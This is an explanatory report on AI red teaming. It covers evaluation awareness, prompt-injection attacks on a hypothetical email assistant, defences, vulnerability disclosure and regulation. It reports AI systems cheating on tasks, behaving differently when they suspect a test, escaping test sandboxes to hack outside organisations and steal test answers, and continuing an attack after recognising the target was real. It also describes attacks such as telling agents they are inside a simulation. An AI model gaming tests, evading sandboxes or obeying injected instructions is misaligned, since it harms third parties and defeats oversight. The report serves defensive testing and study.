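All these calculations assume that a system behaves the same way under test as in use, but language models can often tell the two apart. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), researchers trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of six models. Given one test prompt and one from ordinary use, the classifier could tell which was which more than 70 per cent of the time for every model.

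Whether models act on the difference is less clear. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews conflicting results. In one experiment, adding or removing a model's remarks about being tested changed how often it took covert actions, but in another, on open-weight reasoning models, it had at most a small effect on answers.

The newest models may be more sensitive to being told that they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a task that tempted Anthropic's model to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it. These results come from a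 couple of days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI, in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a gap in the opposite direction. They compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations, where an agent ran into a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. All six made the safe choice less often in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for made a large one. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved the success rate in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real situations was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly. This suggests that a model's behavior in a test depends more on what it thinks the testers want than on whether it spots the test.

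Developers don't yet report enough to show how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its results. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 found signs in 43 per cent of transcripts that the model had privately treated the situation as a test and let this shape a choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36 per cent. cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimates whether the model behaved better or worse as a result. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

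Most of this research concerns cheating and caution, not attacks, so nobody can say how much a model's suspicion that it is being tested shifts a typical ASR. It could lower the rate or raise it. The email assistant might refuse a supplier's odd request because it suspects a test, then agree to the same request from a real stranger. Or it might send the contacts because it has concluded that they are invented and nobody can get hurt. The second possibility is plausible, because one of the most widely successful attacks in the 2026 contest was to tell agents that they were inside a simulation.

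More realistic tests should help. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, from OpenAI, reports that models judged they were being tested about as often in simulated use as in real use, while traditional evaluations showed no such match. Testers of the email assistant could make the same comparison by counting how often the model mentions a test in the sandbox and with real mail. A large difference would be a reason to distrust the sandbox's ASR, but a small one would be only mildly reassuring, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

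## Is AI red teaming a discipline of its own?

A practice can belong to a larger field and still be a discipline. Penetration testing, for example, is a kind of software testing but has its own training, firms and rules of conduct. To qualify, AI red teaming would need most of five things: a target that other testers don't examine, methods they don't use, its own standard for what counts as a finding, skills that their training doesn't supply, and institutions such as shared rules and reporting channels.

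Whether AI red teaming is its own discipline affects who does the work. A company that treats it as part of security will probably give it to people who can break into a mail server but have never considered what a chatbot should tell a user in distress. A company that treats it as part of model safety may give it to people who have thought about that conversation but don't know how to attack a server.

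### Part of software testing

In their 2024 post for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), Spring and Bawa treat AI red teaming as part of AI testing, and AI testing as part of software testing. Engineers have been refining software testing for more than forty years, and Spring and Bawa want AI evaluators to build on that work rather than set up a parallel process. They also respond to three arguments for treating AI as a special case.

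Software testers already pursue two goals that are used to argue that AI red teaming is a discipline of its own. One is to protect people from danger, which the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine posed just as AI can. The other is to check whether a system copes with situations its developers didn't foresee, as testers of automatic brakes do with slippery roads and pedestrians who step out unexpectedly. But these shared goals don't show that the same techniques will work on a model. An engineer can calculate how a car slows on ice and add a safety margin, but nobody has comparable equations for the emails a stranger might write.

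The remaining reason is that models are unpredictable. Spring and Bawa reply that software has always been unpredictable, and they point to race conditions, the type of flaw behind the Therac-25 deaths. In a race condition, the result depends on the order in which overlapping operations finish. Suppose two parts of the email assistant each add a contact to a list of 40. If both read the list before either saves it, the second save erases the first, and the list ends up with 41 contacts instead of 42. This requires unlucky timing, so a tester might run the program a thousand times without seeing it. A model that obeys a stranger's email once in a thousand runs poses the same problem. In both cases, the tester has to repeat the test many times and treat one clean run as weak evidence.

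A race condition resembles a model's randomness but not its sensitivity to wording, so the two flaws need different repairs. A programmer can fix a race condition by locking a shared list so that only one part of the program can change it at a time, which removes the flaw whatever the timing. A model has no equivalent lock. Its developer can switch off the random choice of words, so that the same email nearly always gets the same response, but an attacker can then look for a wording that works every time.

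Spring and Bawa also give an example of sensitivity, a 2021 flaw in the web server NGINX. Changing one or a few bytes of input could give an attacker total control of the machine, but the flaw had a patch. They also cite Rice's theorem, which rules out any general method for deciding whether an arbitrary program has a given behavioural property. Engineers can still prove that a particular program has no race conditions, and sometimes do. For a language model, it is hard even to define "never obeys a stranger" precisely, let alone prove it.

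Spring and Bawa make a good case that AI red teaming is a kind of software testing. They accept that AI needs "some adaptation", but not a drastically different approach. The size of that adaptation is still in dispute, and a lasting difference in how developers repair flaws seems to require a large one.

### A branch of cyber red teaming

Sinha and colleagues classify AI red teaming more narrowly, as a "domain-specific evolution of cyber red-teaming". They argue that attackers look for the easiest way in, whether through the model or the software, so a team allowed to attack only one of the two is not imitating a real adversary. EchoLeak, which required weaknesses in both, supports their argument.

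They also draw on a review, by several of the same researchers, of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on cyber red teaming. All the AI papers described a team exploiting an AI component, which none of the cyber papers did. But the cyber papers covered more stages of an engagement. None of the AI papers reported a team agreeing its scope and rules beforehand, scanning the system, analysing its vulnerabilities or exploiting ordinary software.

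This contrast arises partly because papers about AI red teaming nearly always describe attacks on an AI component, and academic papers tend to present one new technique rather than a complete engagement. In practice, the work is more mixed. In the FFmpeg case, Microsoft's AI red team scanned servers and exploited an outdated video program, which is cyber red teaming by any definition. The review shows that two groups of researchers rarely do each other's work, but it doesn't show that working teams are as divided.

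Merging AI red teaming with cyber red teaming would spare AI testers from reinventing existing methods and tools. Cyber red teams agree rules of engagement with the organisation they attack, study how particular groups of attackers behave, and share large toolkits such as Kali Linux and Metasploit. Sinha and colleagues add that cyber red teaming has already adapted to the internet, cloud services and connected devices. They also criticise AI red-teaming tools as largely research code that ignores the software around the model, but this criticism has become outdated since September 2025, as garak and PyRIT can now test complete applications.

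Some conventional security flaws, like prompt injection, have no complete fix. Sinha and colleagues cite Spectre, a family of flaws in modern processors, in reply to the objection that security teams expect to fix what they find. These processors save time by predicting what a program will do next and working ahead. When a prediction is wrong, the processor discards the work, but this leaves traces from which an attacker can infer secret data. No patch removes the whole family, so the industry blocks known attacks, makes new ones harder and adds other layers of protection.

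Spectre and prompt injection are both weaknesses that come with something customers want. A processor that never worked ahead would be safe from Spectre but much slower, just as an agent that fixed its whole plan before reading any outside text would be safe from many injections but much less useful. However, Spectre is a famous exception in a field where small code changes fix most flaws, while many of the best-known weaknesses of AI models have no known fix.

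Sinha and colleagues concede that AI also brings harms that cyber red teams rarely consider, because those teams mainly protect organisations from losing money or reputation. They advise bringing in psychologists to assess harm to users' mental health, and chemists or virologists to assess help with weapons. Testers who read disturbing material may need support afterwards. Some AI researchers also worry about a model that pursues aims its developers never intended, which would make the software the adversary. Sinha and colleagues compare this to a disloyal employee, a threat that security teams already plan for. A team with all these skills would grow out of cyber red teaming, but many of its members would never have worked in security.

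### A difference in kind

Sinha and colleagues also describe the opposing view, that AI and software are fundamentally different. Its supporters want separate centres for handling reports of AI flaws and separate bounty programmes for finding them. Some also fear that adopting cybersecurity practices would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field.

Security companies often argue that AI red teaming is a discipline of its own. Peterson (2025), in *AI Red Teaming: Insights from the Front Lines of GenAI Security*, says that traditional security measures are not equipped for models that behave unpredictably, absorb biases and respond to subtle manipulation. Peterson works in marketing at TrojAI, an AI security company. Lakera, another AI security company, says AI red teaming differs from conventional testing because the systems are non-deterministic and the attacks are in plain language.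 Both companies benefit if customers believe that their existing tests are inadequate. Non-determinism alone also isn't new, since race conditions can make conventional software non-deterministic.

Microsoft's experience is better evidence, because its AI red team had worked on AI security for years before ChatGPT. According to an account from the team in the trade publication SC Media, the team's tools, taxonomy and processes suddenly stopped working with generative AI, and "we had to start all over again". The team had to reconsider who the attackers were and what harm they could do. But it evidently kept its older skills too, since it found the FFmpeg flaw.

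*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) makes a more careful argument, starting from the definition behind the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. That definition requires a weakness that someone can exploit to damage a component's confidentiality, integrity or availability. A model that treats one group of people unfairly may not meet it. The paper proposes the broader term "flaw" for any unexpected model behaviour outside the purpose and limits the developer has stated.

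Cattell and colleagues also point out that everyone expects models to make some mistakes. A report that a spam filter missed one email is of little use, and even thousands of missed emails may require only a minor update. A report of a simple way to get past the filter is much more valuable. Claims of bias are harder to assess, because the person reporting it may have picked unrepresentative examples, and the vendor may be the only one with the data to check. They therefore want an independent panel that can examine the vendor's confidential data and settle disputes.

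Under the proposal by Cattell and colleagues, the same behaviour could be a flaw in one product and not in another. If an image generator's documentation says that its pictures of professionals match the demographics of the United States, a tester who finds too many male bosses has found a flaw. Without that promise, the same result may not count as one. This gives developers a reason to promise little. They partly address this problem by proposing that once enough people use a model for some purpose, that use should come within its scope whether or not the developer listed it.

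Their argument that models lack distinct exploited and non-exploited states works less well for attacks on agents. A planted contact either reaches the stranger's server or doesn't, and if it does, that is an ordinary loss of confidentiality. They acknowledge something close to this, noting that prompt injection may not matter for a basic chatbot but does for a system with access to email. The sharpest difference they identify is therefore between theft by prompt injection, which fits security's idea of a vulnerability quite well, and bias and other statistical faults, which don't.

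Institutions are not divided as cleanly as this view suggests. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and found that they differ widely in what they accept. OpenAI takes reports of vulnerabilities through one form and harmful content through another. Google defines four kinds of prompt attack but accepts only three in its vulnerability programme. Longpre and colleagues built a single form that accepts every kind of flaw and can send the report to AI developers, incident databases and established security bodies such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University.

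Ghosh helped write the 2024 proposal and is a lead author of the new form. Longpre led the earlier work that Sinha and colleagues cite as a call for separate centres. Their new form adds a channel for AI flaws but connects it to the existing channels. Several organisations helped design the form and have committed to receive its reports. Longpre and colleagues don't yet have figures on whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

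### Red teaming and benchmarking

AI red teaming also has a disputed border with model safety evaluation. One of the eight lessons in Bullwinkel and colleagues' report on Microsoft's work is that "AI red teaming is not safety benchmarking". They raise the problem of harms that nobody has listed yet, and stress that risk depends on the product around the model. That emphasis reflects the kind of work Microsoft's team does. According to SC Media, models made up only 24 per cent of the 100 products it tested. The rest were apps and features (45 per cent), plugins (16 per cent) and copilots, or AI assistants (15 per cent).

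Bullwinkel and colleagues don't want red teaming to replace benchmarks. Red teaming takes more human effort, but once it has found a new harm, such as the spoken scam the team automated, a benchmark can check every new model for it with little work.

People still matter when testing is automated. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* points out that an automated framework can't determine what kinds of failure its users should look for. At the second Generative Red Team contest, judges worked all weekend to assess each submitted report by hand, because whether a model's behaviour counts as a failure is often a matter of opinion.

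The line between red teaming and benchmarking is less clear in practice than in Microsoft's lesson. Dreadnode's agent, for example, pursued a list of 68 attack goals and reported a success rate, which resembles a benchmark with changing prompts. CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* (2025), based partly on a workshop with government, industry and academic researchers, finds that people also confuse red teaming with capability elicitation, or testing what a model can do. One workable distinction is that in red teaming, the response to one test helps determine the next. By this criterion, Dreadnode's method was red teaming, even though the goals were fixed in advance, while replaying its successful prompts on a new model would be benchmarking.

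CSET would like red teaming to use more methods from measurement. It suggests attacking a model both with and without its safeguards to show what the safeguards contribute. It also suggests counting how much a tester must change a successful prompt before it works on the next version of the model. This count would be easy to make but crude, since changing one well-chosen word can matter more than rewriting a paragraph. Adopting these measures would give red teaming more in common with benchmarking, but a benchmark still couldn't supply new attacks.

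### Wider than either

Majumdar and colleagues argue that all these views define red teaming too narrowly. They regard it as an exercise in critical thinking that began with armies questioning their own plans, and think that most AI red teams start too late, when the product already exists. In their scheme, "micro-level" red teaming looks for the limits and failures of a model. "Macro-level" red teaming covers the whole system through seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement.

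At inception, the team asks whether the problem needs AI at all, who wants the system and whom it might harm. At retirement, it asks what happens to stored data and to users who depended on the system. Lawyers, managers and specialists in the product's field take part along with engineers. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) goes further and calls for the public to take part and for the exercise to address differences in power.

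Asking such questions early can prevent problems later. If someone had asked at the design stage why the email assistant should be able to write to strangers without approval, the developers might have required approval from the start, without needing an attack to reveal the problem.

But a team could complete all seven stages without sending the assistant a message. Other organisations call much of this work design review, risk assessment or data governance, and calling it all red teaming makes the statement "we red-teamed the product" harder to check. A customer can ask to see the log of an attack, but it is much less clear what a company could show to prove that it had challenged its assumptions properly.

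Majumdar and colleagues would partly agree about automation. They say that much of the testing now called AI red teaming could be structured and automated, but that "true" red teaming needs a more imaginative approach. In their terms, an automated attack program is a useful testing tool but not a red team. They also warn that cybersecurity practices may not transfer to AI, though their own proposal relies on such practices.

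### A security method with safety goals

*Security methods, safety goals* (Leal, 2025) offers a compromise. Leal, who runs automated attacks on AI assistants, calls the work a security method "in service of safety outcomes". It is a security method because testers start with a threat model, try known attacks and pass their findings to people who can fix the problems. Its purpose is safety because the results include harassment, advice on self-harm and the loss of real money.

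In one of Leal's tests, direct prompt injections succeeded against all 24 models set up as company chatbots, at rates from a few per cent to well over 60 per cent. Leal doesn't say what counted as an attempt or how the judge worked, so the results show little more than that every model failed at least once. Leal's warning about which department owns red teaming is more useful. A security department may measure only breaches and ignore biased treatment or manipulation. A safety department that doesn't think like an attacker may produce impressive documents but miss that the chatbot fails against the first competent jailbreak.

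Leal wants testers to measure expected harm instead of counting exploits. In an invented example, strangers try each of two attacks on the email assistant 100 times a year. The first works 20 per cent of the time and reveals a single contact, costing $5 each time. The second works 1 per cent of the time and sends out the salary file, costing $10,000. Over the year, the first would succeed 20 times and do $100 of harm, while the second would succeed once and do $10,000 of harm. A team that counted successes would fix the less harmful attack first.

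The calculation depends on how often people will attack and how much damage each successful attack will do, and testers rarely know either. It also leaves out harms that don't need an attacker. For example, an image generator asked for a hundred pictures of bosses may show only men, even though nobody is attacking it. A security method can therefore serve only some of the goals of safety.

### A term that covers too much

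These positions are hard to compare because people use "AI red teaming" for such different activities. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) reviewed 104 research papers and six exercises, including the 2023 DEF CON contest and tests of GPT-4, Bing Chat and Claude 2. They found no agreed definition and no standard for what testers should report. Some exercises had a specific aim, such as finding national security risks, while others covered anything "harmful".

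The resources varied just as much. Crowd workers and contest participants had about 30 to 50 minutes per task, and some kept returning to areas where harmful replies were easy to get. Two companies described testing that lasted six or seven months before a model's release. Only half of the exercises led to published examples of harmful behaviour. Every exercise found problems, but none led a developer to withhold the model. The developers may have fixed what the testers found, but they often gave too little detail for outsiders to tell.

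Feffer and colleagues conclude that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater", meaning visible precautions that reassure people without protecting them much. They don't dismiss red teaming, which in all six cases revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They object to using a vague term to satisfy regulators. The US presidential order on AI of October 2023 mentioned red teaming eight times and defined it as broadly as NIST's glossary does. A company could meet a requirement that broad with either six months of expert attacks or an afternoon of prompts.

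They also criticise what researchers choose to test. Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt only with risks that people may disagree about, such as offensive language, and 19 only with risks that they say everyone recognises, such as leaks of private data. Another 14 dealt with both and two with neither. The distinction is less clear than they suggest. They put phishing messages in the second group, but companies regularly send fake phishing emails to train their staff. Still, exploitation-based testing addresses part of this criticism, because people rarely disagree about the effects it looks for.

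All six exercises are at least three years old, and guidance has improved since then. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used security advice, has produced a guide to red teaming generative AI. Resilient Cyber's *Implementing GenAI Red Teaming* reports that OWASP's definition includes mitigating risks as well as identifying vulnerabilities. CSET, however, says that red teaming "does not improve security, it only attempts to measure it". Definitions also differ on whether a red team has to act as an adversary. Some practitioners, at CSET's workshop or elsewhere, have argued that it doesn't. By that definition, Microsoft's test with ordinary requests for pictures of bosses and secretaries would be a normal case of red teaming.

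CSET observed in 2023 that writing prompts to make a chatbot misbehave resembles stress testing more than traditional cyber red teaming. Defining AI red teaming around prompts also leaves out the many AI systems that don't accept text, and attacks such as stealing the model.

### Where the disagreement is real

Much of the dispute is about terminology. Majumdar and colleagues, for example, accept CISA's view that AI red teaming is a subset of testing, but want it to cover far more than most testers cover. Sinha and colleagues want AI red teaming to become part of cybersecurity. Cattell and colleagues want a separate process for AI flaws, but model it on the one security researchers already use.

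AI red teaming is better described as a specialism within security than as an independent discipline. Of the five marks of a discipline, its strongest claim is to its own methods and skills. A conventional penetration tester doesn't usually rewrite a message until a model produces the output they want, or judge whether a chatbot's reply would harm someone in distress. The model is new to security testers, but they already know the software around it. For attacks on agents, AI red teaming takes its best standard of evidence from penetration testing, and it shares many of its institutions with security. Tests for bias and harmful content fit less well within security, because they depend on standards that the security field has never had to set.

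Classifying AI red teaming doesn't settle who is responsible for a failure. When the email assistant sends contacts to a stranger, the company that built it can blame the model for obeying, and the company that trained the model can blame the missing approval step. Departments within a company can blame each other in the same way. At Microsoft, the red team reports what it finds and the product teams make the repairs. A joint security and safety team would make it less likely that both departments leave the connection between model and software untested, though it wouldn't decide who must pay for a repair.

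People also disagree about which harms deserve testing. In 2025, the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to Leal, the new remit concentrated on threats such as bioweapons, cyberattacks and fraud, and dropped bias and other social harms. The change matters in practice to anyone who thinks bias is a serious danger, because it determines what public testers spend their time on.

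The hardest practical question is when testers can close a finding. Installing a secure version of FFmpeg closed that case. For AI, Forrester's *How To Build AI Red Teams That Actually Work* advises testers to run each prompt many times and report the risk as a probability, which it calls an enormous shift from the "found it, fix it" approach of penetration testing. Suppose an attack on the email assistant works in 20 of 100 runs, and more training reduces this to one. A model evaluator would report a large improvement, while a penetration tester would report that the attack still works.

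If the developers then require the user to approve every message to a new address, including replies, the contacts stay private unless the user approves the message. The penetration tester could close the finding even though the model still obeys the stranger once in 100 runs. Cattell and colleagues would save the attack and rerun it periodically, because a fix to one version of a model may not carry over to the next.

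## How do the three kinds of testing fit together in practice?

A developer can run the tests that need fewer resources while building a product, but can attack the whole product only once it exists. The table gives one workable order for testing the email assistant. The stopping rules are reasonable for an assistant that handles private mail, but another product might need different ones.

| Stage | Test | Main cost | What stops the release |
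|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Review of permissions and likely attackers | A few people's time | A way to send private data to strangers without approval |
| Every code change | Code and library scans, and forged tool requests | Minutes of computing, plus sorting false alarms | A confirmed flaw, or a forbidden request that goes through |
| New model or system prompt | Safety benchmark and ordinary tasks | Hundreds or thousands of model replies | A clear rise in harmful replies or failed tasks |
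| Complete product | Automated attacks, with experts for new tools | Thousands of full runs, plus checking by hand | Any confirmed theft of private data |
| Every later update | Replay of saved attacks | Hundreds of full runs or more | An old attack that works again |
| Operation | Monitoring, outside reports and new attacks | Staff who can respond | A serious attack, which should lead the developers to switch off the affected tool |

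Attacks on the complete product use the most computing because every attempt runs the whole assistant. If a run costs five cents, 200 attempts at each of 40 goals (8,000 runs) cost $400, while replaying 60 saved attacks 20 times each costs $60. Staff time probably costs more than either, since somebody has to build the sandbox, check the successes and work out which ones share a cause.

OWASP's *AI security testing* recommends confirming that each control works in normal use before attacking it. Otherwise, testers can't tell a control that an attack defeated from one that never worked. It also recommends testing the rules on tool calls without the model. For the email assistant, a tester would send a forged request to mail the contact list to a new address directly to the software that enforces approval. This takes almost no effort and should give the same result every time. If the approval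 rule exists only in the system prompt, there is no such software to test, and the developers have found a serious problem before running any attacks.

### Deciding whether to release

Under OWASP's guidance, a product fails a test if the possible harm is unacceptable given how likely someone is to try the attack. Testers should assume that attackers already know the attack. Anyone can email the assistant, and nobody can recall a stolen contact list, so one confirmed theft should stop the release even if it took 1,000 attempts. Fixing an attack that makes a summary sound rude could wait until after the release. OWASP also lets developers accept some attacks that trigger an alert, if the response comes quickly enough to limit the harm, but an alert would be little help once the contacts had been stolen.

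Benchmarks need a different rule, because few models get a perfect score. The developers could compare the new version with the one already in use. If harmful replies rise from 10 to 30 in 1,000, they should hold the release and read the replies. A fall from 10 to 5 would be an improvement, but they should still run the attacks on the complete product.

If no attack succeeds, the developers still need to know what the testers tried. OWASP advises testing with the same model, prompts, tools, permissions and filters as the live product, and counts gaps in coverage as findings. For example, testers who hid instructions in messages but not in attachments should report that gap, and the developers could release the assistant with attachments switched off.

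### Turning an attack into a regression test

Suppose an attacker gets the contacts by asking the assistant to reply to a message. The testers save the message, the contents of the sandbox, the versions of the model and system prompt, and the check for the planted contact. They then repeat the attack 100 times, and it works 20 times.

That rate determines how many clean runs the testers need after the repair. If the repair had changed nothing, the attack would fail in all 14 independent runs only about 4 per cent of the time (0.8^14). For an attack that works 2 per cent of the time, they need 149 clean runs for similar assurance. Even then, they know only that the attack works less often than before.

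They should also save a harmless version of the task, in which the user asks the assistant to reply to a colleague with one supplier's phone number. Without it, a fix that stopped the assistant from replying to anyone would pass.

The saved attack becomes less useful as the model, the product and attackers' methods change. A new model may refuse that particular message, so the attack could fail even if a programmer has accidentally removed the approval step. The forged tool request would still reveal that mistake. The assistant may also gain a calendar tool that the saved message doesn't test. In Google's tests of Gemini 2.5, new attacks through its calendar tool were far more successful than replayed ones.

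OWASP therefore recommends reviewing the attacks at each rerun and adding variations, such as synonyms and encodings. It also suggests keeping attacks whose results the developers accepted. For example, a rude summary matters little while only the user reads it, but it would matter more if the assistant later posted summaries to a customer forum.

### When nobody can patch the model

Sinha and colleagues suggest recording a class of weakness, such as prompt injection, separately from a particular vulnerability, such as the reply attack. The developers can close the reply attack record once the approval step blocks the attack, but they should leave the prompt injection record open and limit what a hijacked model can do.

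The most dependable protection is narrower permissions, which the NCSC recommends. For example, the software could refuse to open the full contact list while a stranger's message is in the model's input. Ordinary code enforces this rule, so rewording the message won't bypass it. However, narrower permissions also mean that users have to do some legitimate tasks by hand.

Asking the user to confirm an action keeps the product more useful but relies on the user's attention. The software, not the model, should write the confirmation and show the actual recipient and contents, because a hijacked model could describe a theft as a routine reply. OWASP advises testers to attack this step too, by making requests seem urgent or by sending so many that people approve them without reading. Developers should therefore reserve confirmation for consequential actions, such as emailing a new address or deleting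 mail.

A third option is to isolate untrusted text. One model, with no tools, reads the stranger's message and fills in a form with entries from a fixed list, such as "invoice" or "meeting request". A second model, which has the tools, receives only the form, so the hidden instruction never reaches it. The protection is weaker if the form allows free text, because the first model could copy the instruction there. An attacker might also trick the first model into choosing the wrong entry.

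Monitoring can catch attacks that get past these limits if someone can act in time. When a message contains several contacts, the software could alert the user and wait ten minutes before sending it. Testers should check that an attack can't make the agent suppress or alter its own logs, a check OWASP includes in penetration tests of agents.

These limits matter most for products built on open-weight models. Sinha and colleagues point out that developers can't repair such a model after release, because other people already have copies.

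### What gets a CVE number

In ordinary vulnerability disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw privately to the vendor, the vendor prepares a fix, and a public record with a CVE number lists the affected versions. This process can work for prompt injection too. For example, a record in the GCVE vulnerability database describes how an attacker could use prompt injection to steal the contents of a private issue, or work item, from GitLab, a platform for managing code. Customers who ran GitLab themselves could fix the flaw by installing a newer version.

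CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists 32 vulnerabilities under the weakness class for prompt injection. The true number is probably higher, because a record may cite a different weakness, such as code injection.

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that a CVE number should nearly always go to the software around the model. Giving a model a CVE number because it is open to jailbreaks would only restate a weakness all models share, without helping users fix it. NVIDIA allows an exception for a model that someone has deliberately poisoned during training, because the fault then belongs to one set of weights.

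This rule suits NVIDIA because it publishes models, but the CVE programme's AI working group also holds that most problems arise in applications. The CVE Board (2025) discussed the group's draft guidance that October. The approach sends reports to people who can fix the problem, but a weakness in one model may affect 50 products and lead to 50 separate records, or to none.

By July 2026, the programme had a more urgent problem. Participants at a forum on vulnerabilities found with AI, mostly in ordinary software, described rising numbers of reports, many of them duplicates or false alarms. They reached no clear consensus on how far to change the system (CVE Program, 2026). One speaker wanted records to show how vulnerabilities combine, which would help with cases like EchoLeak. Separate guidance from the CVE Program recommends recording the configurations and conditions an attack needs, which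 for an agent could include its permissions and model version.

### Safety bounties and missing channels

Safety bounties cover some problems that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities. OpenAI (2026) opened one in March that includes attacks in which outside text hijacks a user's agent and causes a harmful action or a leak, if the attack works at least half the time. This threshold saves OpenAI from investigating flukes, but it also excludes attacks that work only a tenth of the time, which are still dangerous if the attacker can keep trying.

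OpenAI's programme excludes jailbreaks, although the company occasionally runs private campaigns on particular harms, such as biological risks. Reports about Google's bounty seem to conflict, most likely because Google pays for the harmful action a prompt injection causes and not for the injection alone. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* says prompt injections are out of scope. But OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* says the qualifying bugs include an injection that sends a summary of someone's email to the attacker.

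Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 AI vendors and found that 96 offered no way to report a vulnerability. Only 48 mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Of those, 71 per cent accepted reports of prompt injection, 45 per cent accepted reports of harmful output, 27 per cent of jailbreaks and 17 per cent of hallucinations. Yet most of the public incidents they studied concerned content safety, where vendors are least willing to take reports.

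Someone who finds a jailbreak that works on five companies' models may have to file five different reports. Longpre and colleagues found reporting forms with 7 to 53 fields, and only 3 of the 12 systems they surveyed allowed anonymous reports. Most had no standard fields for the model's version or the product the person used it through, though developers need both to reproduce the problem.

### When the test itself does harm

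Testers can break the law or damage someone else's system, so they need rules of engagement before they start. The rules should specify which systems, accounts and data the testers may use, and who can stop the test. OpenAI's bounty requires tests of MCP tools to respect the terms of any third party involved. Sexual images of children are generally illegal to possess, so if a model produces them, even collecting evidence can be a crime. Only one of the 12 reporting systems in Longpre and colleagues' survey gave guidance on such material.

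In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that tests of their models had harmed outsiders. The tests measured how well the models could hack other systems, not how well the models resisted attack. Like red teaming an agent, these tests depended on a sandbox, and the sandbox failed in both cases.

OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype, had escaped an isolated test environment. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals and left out its usual safeguards to measure their full abilities. The models exploited an unknown flaw in software that connected the environment to outside code libraries. They then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to steal answers to the test. They also used exposed login details for four accounts on other services. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the episode "a significant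 security incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*).

The disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models had reached the internet and gained access to three organisations' systems. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) linked the case to OpenAI's, but the causes differed. Anthropic's models did not have to break through a barrier, because a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside testing company, had left internet access open.

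The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access and set no limits on where the models could look. In one scenario, the invented target shared its name with a real company's website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked that company and reached a database with several hundred rows of data. It continued after recognising that the system was real. In another scenario, a newer research model stopped once it realised that its target was real. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from so few cases.

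The earliest incidents happened in April, but Anthropic found them only in its July review. It says it would have helped to check every route to the internet beforehand and to monitor the tests as they ran. The email assistant's testers could start by sending a harmless message from the sandbox to an outside account they control and confirming that it never arrives. They should also give the planted contacts addresses on domains reserved for examples, so that no invented company's address belongs to a real one.

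The European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information in October. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing their answers in early December. According to people who spoke to Bloomberg, formal investigations could open that month or in January. Fines under the EU's AI Act can reach 3 per cent of a company's yearly sales.

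It isn't clear whether the Act covers models that escape from testing, a question raised in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Lawyers dispute the Act's reach, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The Act exempts research, but Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks.

### What laws and standards ask for

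Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to evaluate each model, including by conducting and documenting adversarial testing. A benchmark of ordinary prompts wouldn't be enough. The article doesn't specify whether a fixed set of known attacks would suffice, or how hard the attacker must try. The duty falls on the model's provider, so it wouldn't normally apply to a company that builds an email assistant on someone else's model.

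OWASP's guide is voluntary but more demanding. Testers can start with a public collection of attacks, but they must adapt those attacks to the product's data and tools if it is more than a standard chatbot. A benchmark score could therefore cover only the first part of the testing. OWASP also recommends conventional security testing for agents, because an MCP server can have ordinary web flaws.

NIST's guidance is voluntary too. Its CAISI centre began an initiative on standards for AI agents in early 2026, but this doesn't require developers to run any particular test. A developer could follow NIST's draft advice on benchmarks and report only a score. In CAISI's AgentDojo exercise, new attacks succeeded far more often than existing ones, which is a good reason to do more than that.

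An Illinois law, SB 315, will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers starting in 2028. If auditors compare a company's work with its published safety plan, a benchmark score will be enough wherever the company promised only a benchmark. Where it promised adversarial testing, it should expect to show records of the attacks, including failed attempts.
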